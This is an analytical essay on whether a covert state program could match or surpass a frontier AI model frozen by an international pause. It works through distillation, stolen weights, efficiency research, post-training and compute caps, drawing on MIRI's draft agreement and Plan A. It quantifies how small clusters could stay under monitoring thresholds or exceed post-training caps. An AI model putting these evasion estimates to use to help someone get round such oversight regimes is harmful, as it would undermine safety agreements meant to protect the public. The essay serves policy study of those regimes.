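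Defenses of this kind delay copying less when the teacher model never goes out of date. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1 billion over the same period. Matching a frontier model in all areas presumably takes far more data than distilling R1 did, but a program with several years to wait could accumulate it slowly. The program would still need chips to train on the data, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute.

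### Open and stolen weights

A program that has the frozen model's weights (its parameters) can catch up without training anything, so its catch-up compute falls from T*/A to almost zero. It still needs compute to run the model. A program might get the weights because the developer publishes them or because someone steals them.

Governments would find it hard to reverse either event. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the file from spreading if only a small group had it, though they could hardly be sure. If thousands of people had downloaded a model small enough to run on unmonitored chips, stopping its use could be effectively impossible.

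Beyond parity, stolen weights save compute only as a starting point for further training. The file doesn't contain the training data or the experiments behind the model, and a state that wants thousands of copies working at once still needs the chips to run them. In the earlier example, stolen weights save all of the 10²⁵ FLOP needed to catch up. A model with ten times the effective compute needs 10²⁶ FLOP, and the weights save at most a tenth of that, even if the program can resume training exactly where the original developer stopped.

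Models with published weights are usually behind the frontier, because the companies with the best models don't release their weights. A program that starts from the best open model gets that model's capability without having to develop it, but has to close the remaining gap itself.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so an 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute.

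Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's results for particular skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot access, with nine public ones.

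| Source | What the test covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
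| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that followers are better at matching familiar benchmarks than at matching the models behind the scores. For example, SCSP puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 points on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and US government assessment of cyber capabilities, where top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A covert program could match the frozen model on an index and still be well behind it at the tasks that matter to the program.

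The gap between the US and Chinese frontiers has narrowed since 2023, though not steadily. Using Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts it at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In *2028*, Anthropic says the US leads by "at least several months" and thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the United States closed off both distillation and China's access to American chips. That gives a rough idea of how much distillation and chip access together help China. However, Anthropic is lobbying for both measures and does not estimate the effect of distillation alone.

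Followers have come this close with much less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, and a speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much. If general progress in methods explained the whole difference, a would have to be above 150. Copying probably explains part of the difference, and an inefficient GPT-5 training run or an error in the compute estimate might also contribute.

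A follower's lag in months only roughly predicts how long it would take to catch a leader that stopped. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines a new open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The open model GLM-5.2 matched the score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 9 points higher. If a follower kept up its pace after the leader stopped, it would catch up in roughly the length of its lag. But some of that pace comes from copying the leader, which helps less as the gap closes. On the other hand, the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which would stop during a pause.

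### When a copy passes the original

Pure imitation generally cannot surpass the frontier, because a student that reproduced its teacher perfectly would only equal it. Imitation can also hold back a student that is already better than its teacher at something. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions), distillation removed far more mistakes than it added. But on some jets, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students toward the teacher's mistakes on those jets.

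Most real projects combine imitation with other training. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) uses a teacher to guide a student that also learns by reinforcement. The paper warns that the student may come to outperform its fixed teacher on certain problems, and that the teacher's guidance could then mislead it. The student surpasses the teacher on those problems by learning from its own successes and failures. A student with several teachers might also beat each of them on an overall index by copying mathematics from one and programming from another, even if it doesn't exceed the best teacher in either subject.

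Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest real case. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that this further-trained version of Kimi K3 scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. US agencies accuse Moonshot, among other companies, of distilling American models, but nobody outside the company knows how much of K3.1 Pro's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own training. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). OpenAI had by then released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If a pause had frozen the frontier at GPT-6 Astra, Moonshot would have passed it, at least on this index, by further training a model it already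 had.

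## Whether efficiency research continues when large training runs stop

The yearly gain a in the catch-up formula depends on researchers finding better methods, which they need compute to test. Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader, and a pause could reduce both. Companies barred from training large models have less reason to look for better ways to train them, which leaves a covert program with less to copy. The program can do its own research, but only on the chips it has. How much a pause slows efficiency gains therefore depends largely on how much compute the research takes.

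### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. When a paper left out these details, he sometimes got them from its authors.

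Research can require many chips even when it uses few total operations. For example, a new way of splitting a model across chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so researchers can test it without training a whole model, but the test takes many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, but one of those nine, a scheme called PTD-P, still needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

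Many of the others needed very little compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at 40 percent utilization could repeat them in about 28 hours.

However, total operations per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations with negligible operations. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

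Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have stayed within a compute cap. About half took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half ran on hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result for eight H100s is weaker than it looks because Barnett's table has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP. The innovations with known hardware are therefore mostly those that took less compute. The catalog also mixes old and new work, and seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s about eight months. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow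 progress.

Several of his other caveats also suggest that the true compute requirements are higher. The papers seldom report failed experiments. They often leave out the later, larger tests that convinced developers to use a method in a frontier model. The catalog covers only pretraining, and only models whose developers published their methods. It also counts a minor improvement the same as the transformer. On the other hand, these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or let their chips run for longer.

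A covert program with 10,000 H100s could run any single experiment on this scale without much difficulty. The innovation in the catalog that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, which such a cluster could complete in about 27 hours at 40 percent utilization. Barnett's median innovation of 2028 would take about three days. The harder problem would be the number of ideas the program has to try before one works. Recruiting in secret could also be a problem, since companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations.

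### Innovations that pay off only in large runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) separates compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help a lot in large runs but do little or even harm in small ones. It is the source of the figures from Josephson, one of its authors, in the discussion of scale-dependent methods above. The paper measures each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much.

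They estimate from published results a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and class both as compute-dependent. They estimate a gain of about 1.7 each for layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary position embeddings, which represent word order. They class both of these as compute-independent.

They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They compared how many steps a model needed with and without each method to reach a given loss.

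| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

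The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less efficient. The theory predicts that direction, but neither method helped at either size, so the evidence for large gains at scale comes from other papers. The results for the compute-independent methods fit the theory less well. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although by definition it should stay about the same. Two model sizes and short training runs are too little evidence to tell whether that decline continues. FlashAttention's gain of 1 is also a little misleading, because it does the same calculation while moving less data, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

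In a more thorough test, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The actual combined improvement was only 7.9-fold, because the gains partly overlap.

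They also trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. Extending the trends to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, well below the 20,000-fold that Ho quoted from this work for larger runs. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the "Chinchilla" rule of scaling up data and parameters equally, account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms. A small error in the slopes of the trends would change the total a lot.

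The widening follows from algebra. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can still remove falls with compute C as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. The compute-equivalent gain then grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). If α/β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.2, and a method with a gain of 1.2 in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would have a gain of about 4.8 at 10²² and 19 at 10²⁵. Someone who tested it at 10¹⁹ might easily overlook such a modest improvement.

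So an innovation can take little compute to find and still be useful mainly in large runs. The transformer is the best example, because its first experiments could run on one H100 but most of its benefit came at a scale its inventors had not tried. Developing the Chinchilla rule, by contrast, took about 10²³ FLOP, well above GPT-2's training compute, because a scaling rule is hard to check without training larger models. Going by Barnett's catalog, almost anyone would have enough compute to develop the transformer, the more valuable of the two, but the catalog leaves out the compute that other people later used to show how far it would scale.

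A small hidden cluster therefore gains less from such methods, and Gundlach and colleagues find that small developers' gains have been closer to the pace of hardware improvement. The cluster's operators also can't easily tell when a new method is worth scaling up. If Sanderson and colleagues had judged sparse attention by their smaller model alone, they would have thought it doubled the compute needed for training.

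The lack of full-scale tests is less of a problem for matching the frozen model than for surpassing it, because other developers have already tested that model's methods at full scale. Methods discovered after the freeze may never have been tested at that scale.

The transformer result also casts doubt on using past rates of progress to predict progress during a pause. As runs get larger, the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer seems to grow about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A covert program would presumably start with modern transformers, so it could not get the gain from switching to them again. This problem affects Scher's and Ho's recent estimates less, since the models they compare are almost all transformers already. But if some of the measured progress comes from old methods working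 better in larger runs, that part would stop when the runs stop growing.

It is unclear how large a cluster must be for useful research. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gains to compute-dependent methods, and expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of new ones. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs at frontier scale are possible. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a promising method. If that is right, a program with 10,000 H100s could do this kind of research, but researchers with a cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 would mostly be guessing.

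### How much research slows when compute falls

Research elasticity, written ε, measures how strongly the speed of research responds to the compute available for it. Speed is proportional to research compute to the power ε. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the example of ε = 1/2, where four times the compute doubles the speed. With the same ε, a hundredth of the compute reduces the speed to a tenth.

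In the catch-up formula, if research runs at a fraction s of its former speed, the yearly gain drops from a to aˢ and the wait becomes 1/s times as long. The table assumes a = 10 and a program that can put a tenth of the frozen model's compute into a single run. That program would wait one year at full research speed.

| Research elasticity | Wait if the world's research compute falls to 1/10 | Wait if it falls to 1/100 |
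|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1/2 | 3.2 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 100 years |

The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally. The table assumes that the number and skill of researchers stay the same and that ε is constant over a hundredfold cut. Past data come from years when research compute was growing, so they are a poor guide to what happens when most of it disappears. Still, the table shows that uncertainty about ε matters at least as much as the disagreement over a. Depending on ε, a pause that cut research compute to a hundredth might stretch a one-year wait to about three years or make catching up impractical.

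### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A program short of chips could try to compensate with more or better researchers, who would get more out of each experiment by choosing experiments carefully. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which is a different quantity from ε, measures how well this works. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments to run. When scarce compute is a strong complement to labor, research speed depends mostly on compute, so ε is high.

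Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

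The second version of the model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models. Frontier models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen, so each such experiment costs more than it used to. With this change and the same 27 observations, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make labor and frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

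Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, although the second model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with later evidence that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. The staff figures don't separate researchers from salespeople, and much of the wage data is guesswork. The baseline has somewhat better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

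If the second model is closer to the truth, a freeze helps the research of a covert program that aims only to match a frozen model. The training run it needs gets smaller each year as methods improve, so the same chips can run more experiments near that size. In an open race, frontier models keep growing, and a constant stock of chips can run fewer and fewer experiments near their size. The program loses this advantage if it aims to go well beyond the frozen model, because the runs it has to prepare for get larger again.

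Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. It recommends that companies publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on assumptions like the one-third ratio. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says experimental compute might be a strong complement to labor but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

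*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It also cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of how much progress extra research labor brings. A value above 1 means that AI systems doing all the research could keep speeding it up, even as ideas get harder to find. The central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. However, research compute was also growing during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to labor may have come from extra experiments. A covert program with a fixed stock of chips would not have the compute for those extra experiments. The same doubt applies if AI models replace its human researchers, because they would add labor but no chips.

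For large models, the elasticity of substitution seems more likely to be below 1, since even very good researchers need to test whether a method scales. This guess is based more on the scaling experiments than on the economic estimates. A pause on large runs would therefore probably slow efficiency research substantially but not stop it.

### Restricting research or publishing it

Scher and colleagues argue that a pause has to restrict research as well as training. If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. Progress can also come in sudden leaps that give governments little warning. Research outside deep learning could succeed too, perhaps with far less hardware than any cap would cover.

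Their draft covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would classify this research as either controlled, in which case it would monitor the work, or prohibited. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. They would also check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

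The best argument for this policy is that a covert program could use everything public at the start of the pause but would have to make every later improvement itself. The drafters think the policy can be policed because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments have tried comparable measures before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and an international center founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

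The main objection to restricting research is that it leaves little for inspectors to find. Barnett's results suggest that much useful work fits on eight H100s, half of what the draft allows outside monitored sites, so inspectors would have to watch people rather than chips. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The line between general methods and particular uses is also blurry, because a better way to train a medical model may work for any model. A state that runs a covert program can hardly be relied on to police its own researchers. If the restrictions stopped only law-abiding researchers, the covert program might be the one place where methods still improved.

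Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, says the plan's first two principles are buying time and total research transparency. Companies would have to publish almost all of their algorithms, code and experiments, but not their model weights or much of their training data. The two governments would also limit algorithmic progress and steer development so that most capability gains come from more training compute.

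Those two parts of the policy support each other. If the lawful frontier advances mainly through larger runs, its progress does little to help a covert program with fixed hardware, which can copy published methods but not a hundred thousand chips. Publication also weakens the commercial reason to look for better methods, because rivals would get each one immediately. It lets outside researchers check whether the training is safe, and makes it harder for a company or government to break the rules unnoticed. Even with publication, some kinds of progress would not spread easily, including large datasets, libraries of training tasks and methods that need scale.

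One objection is that a covert program can read any published research. Plan A gives a very rough guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under full transparency, 47 percent if researchers worked behind a security boundary and released redacted reports, and 14 percent if they had to stay inside and could send nothing out. With a = 10, a program with a tenth of the frozen model's compute would take 1.5 years to match it under full transparency, 2.1 years with redacted reports and about seven years with researchers shut in. This assumes that the percentages are shares of progress measured in logarithms and that the program finds no methods of its own. Plan A would hold a below 10, so the actual waits would be longer, but the ratios between them would be the same.

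The commercial argument may also be weaker than it sounds. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it, so researchers evidently don't need secrecy as a motive. A company that is first with a better method can also profit from it before others catch up. Governments would then have to rely mainly on direct limits on research, and they would have much the same trouble as MIRI's inspectors in deciding which work to stop. If they failed to stop the right work, they couldn't undo the mistake once the method was published.

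Plan A accepts the leak because it considers badly made regulation more dangerous than covert projects and expects public research to improve the regulation. It can also tolerate a faster leak than MIRI can, because its hardware limits need to work only until the pause is due to end in 2040. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and in that time even a slow leak would eventually bring a dangerous model within reach of a few chips.

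## What it takes to go past the frozen frontier

Better methods help a covert program whether it wants to match the frozen model or beat it. To beat it, the program needs more effective compute than its rivals put into that model:

C × A > T*

To surpass the frozen model by a factor of m, the program needs C × A = m × T*, where C is the compute it can put into one training run. As before, A is the program's efficiency and T* is the frozen model's training compute.

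In the earlier example, the frozen model was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If m is 10 and the program's methods are no better than the frozen model's, the program needs 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 1,000 days on 100,000 H100s. With methods ten times as efficient, it would take 100 days on the same chips, or about two years and nine months on 10,000 H100s.

### What a tenfold excess buys

DeepMind published a scaling law in 2022 along with its Chinchilla model. It has the same form as the model of loss that Ho and colleagues used, with a fixed minimum and penalties that shrink as parameters (N) and data (D) grow:

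L = E + P/N^0.34 + Q/D^0.28

Training compute is proportional to N × D. If a developer splits compute optimally between the two, both penalties fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss (the loss above the minimum E) by about 30 percent, and a hundred times the compute cuts it roughly in half.

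For a model of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the law's published constants imply that the fixed minimum makes up about 95 percent of the loss. Ten times the compute would therefore reduce total loss by only about 1.5 percent, but that increase is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ivanov's November 2026 analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, so 15 points is about eleven months of progress at the pace of the open race. The 12 months of full-speed progress that Gan treats as decisive would correspond to an m of about 13.

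Loss doesn't translate simply into capability, though. It averages over every word in a body of text, and no theory connects a given loss to a given skill. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's chart. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability. At 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that 22-point gap equals about a 30-fold increase.

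The choice of test data is a smaller worry. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and critics suspected that newer models did well there because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov measured the loss of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and got similar results from all three. A developer could also deliberately give a capable model a bad loss. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity (another way of expressing loss) but could still be extremely capable.

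So m is best read as a rough measure of a program's overall distance from the frozen model. It doesn't show whether the program has acquired a particular dangerous skill.

### The second stretch

A program that can put a fraction f of the frozen model's compute into one run catches up after ln(1/f)/ln(a) years, where a is the yearly gain in efficiency. Suppose that beyond the frontier efficiency grows by a factor b each year instead. Surpassing the frozen model by a factor m then takes a further ln(m)/ln(b) years, and the whole project takes

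t = ln(1/f)/ln(a) + ln(m)/ln(b)

With f = 1/100 and a = 3, the program needs 4.2 years to catch up. If b is also 3, it needs another 2.1 years to reach m = 10, for a total of about 6.3 years. If b is 1.5, the second stretch takes 5.7 years and the total is about 9.9. The table gives the length of the second stretch for other cases.

| Excess over the frozen model | Approximate index points | b = 3 | b = 1.5 | b = 1.1 |
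|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 7 years |
| 10 times | 15 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 24 years |
| 100 times | 30 | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | 48 years |

When b equals a, the formula reduces to ln(m/f)/ln(a). The frontier then makes no difference to the calculation, and surpassing the frozen model takes as long as catching up with a model m times as large. For example, a program with a tenth of the frozen model's compute would take as long to reach m = 10 as a program with a hundredth would take to reach parity.

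At the other extreme, b is 1 and methods stop improving at the frontier. Waiting then doesn't help, and the program needs m times as much compute as it took to catch up, which means more chips or much longer runs. So passing the frontier is a different kind of task from matching it only if progress slows past the frontier; otherwise it just takes a longer wait.

### Whether progress slows past the frontier

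Assuming that the pace of progress changes exactly at parity is a simplification. A program with a hundredth of the frozen model's compute could copy every method behind that model and still fall short by a factor of 100. To reach parity, it needs methods a hundred times as efficient, which nobody has when the pause begins. A small program therefore runs out of the leader's methods to copy long before it reaches parity. Only a program with about as much compute as the leader would run out of them at parity. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year from the start, the program with a hundredth of the compute would need 11.4 years to reach parity and 17 years to reach m = 10.

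Some kinds of help end at or near parity with the frozen model. The program can distill that model into a student, but a student that only imitates it will generally not pass it. Beyond parity, the researchers also no longer know that their goal is reachable, so they can't tell a bad idea from a good one that needs more work.

Another reason to expect slower progress is that the program has to run the failed experiments itself. A failure can be expensive even for a rich company, as OpenAI's trouble with scaling up pretraining suggests. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three or four months. With a tenth of the chips, a run that size would take over two years, so one failed run could take up most of the second stretch.

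A program that surpasses the frozen model through better methods alone avoids part of this risk, because it never needs a larger run than the leader's, and the leader has already shown that hardware and software can work at that scale. The methods would still be new, and some may help only in large runs.

The main reason to doubt a slowdown is that published research, such as a more efficient training method, remains useful after a model passes the best lawful one. Under Plan A's publication rules, outside researchers would keep supplying such methods throughout the pause. Epoch AI also notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. A follower that copies what it can saves on research and can spend the savings on new methods or more compute.

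Leaders improve quickly even though they have no one ahead of them to copy. By Ivanov's figures, the best open models have gained 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If copying were the main source of speed, the followers should have been faster. But the leaders' compute grew enormously over the same years, while a covert program's might not grow at all, so this comparison is weak evidence about b on a fixed stock of chips.

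This formula is too crude for me to put my own guess into it, but the evidence seems to favor a value of b below a and well above 1. A b of 3 is quite possible if the world keeps publishing, but 1.5 may be optimistic if research restrictions work and the program is on its own.

### Further training of an existing model

The calculation so far assumes that the program trains a new model from scratch. A program that has the frozen model's parameters can instead train that model further. This applies to a country whose own laboratory built the model, and to anyone who obtains a copy.

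Further training can add a lot, as it did at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov measured the same effect across companies, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's index score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model after pretraining). With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52 percent of the yearly rise for the best open models.

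At 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, a gain of 6.9 points a year corresponds to b of about 2.9. A program that kept up this pace with the frozen model's parameters would reach m = 10 in a little over two years without new pretraining.

There are good reasons to expect smaller gains at the frozen frontier. Many open models learned partly from stronger closed models, but a program working at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Developers were also spending more on reinforcement learning in those years, so the trend can't be attributed to better methods alone. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the best closed models, especially if post-training and compute at the time of use became the only ways to improve.

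Going past the frozen frontier can take very little compute. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a reasoning model it built on DeepSeek-V3. That was 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. It equals about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization and ignoring the difference between the H800 and the H100. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in ten hours.

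The same percentage of the example frozen model's training compute would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or five weeks on 10,000 H100s. Pretraining an equally large model on those chips would take almost three years. These figures exclude the experiments needed to find a good method. They are also based on an early reasoning model, and a model frozen today would already have had far more reinforcement learning.

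That matters because the gains level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits the share of problems a model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning compute, C:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the score before training, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. With k = 1, ten times C_mid yields 91 percent of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99 percent. Extra compute soon adds almost nothing, but methods have different ceilings, so a better method can make further training worthwhile again. The paper also found that the early part of a run predicts the final result well. A covert program could therefore abandon weak methods before using much compute on them, which is harder in pretraining.

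The ceiling also depends on the base model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so the model has to succeed at least occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple steps. Some could perform each step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning didn't help them. After a modest number of worked examples, the models occasionally found full solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. Past the frontier, no better model exists to write such examples, so the program would need human experts or some other way to find the first solutions.

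*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that the amount of pretraining changes how a model responds to reinforcement learning, and cites earlier evidence that gains from post-training can saturate. The frozen model would have the strongest base available, so it is the best starting point. But after some number of improvements, the program would probably need a better base model, which would again require a full training run.

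### Why MIRI's draft caps post-training separately

MIRI's draft allows new training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP but limits further training of models from before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them openly available. Governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but the drafters think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

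A single cap would apply the same limit to two very different cases. A new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has received only that much training. If a developer uses the same amount to further train the frozen model in the example, the result also retains the original 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The separate cap allows only 0.03 percent more training on that model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have slightly exceeded that cap.

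Limits aimed only at pretraining have the same weakness. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. If Ivanov's result applies to closed models, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

The post-training cap would be harder to enforce than the cap on new models, because violating it takes little hardware. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s outside monitored sites could reach the cap of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. They would need about six months at the 40 percent utilization assumed above, with the number format the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would pass the cap in seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that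 innovations that make much better use of post-training, or of compute at inference, would be a major risk to the agreement.

### More compute at the time of use

A program can also get more out of a model without further training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time companies gave models more compute to run, used more reinforcement learning and introduced long written reasoning. These changes happened within a few months, so the data can't show how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent training has not focused on such a restricted setting.

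Researchers disagree about how much of the progress depends on ever-higher running costs. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the position in its title. One way to check is to compare the growth rate of running costs with that of the length of tasks models can complete. If costs are rising faster, part of the progress comes from higher spending.

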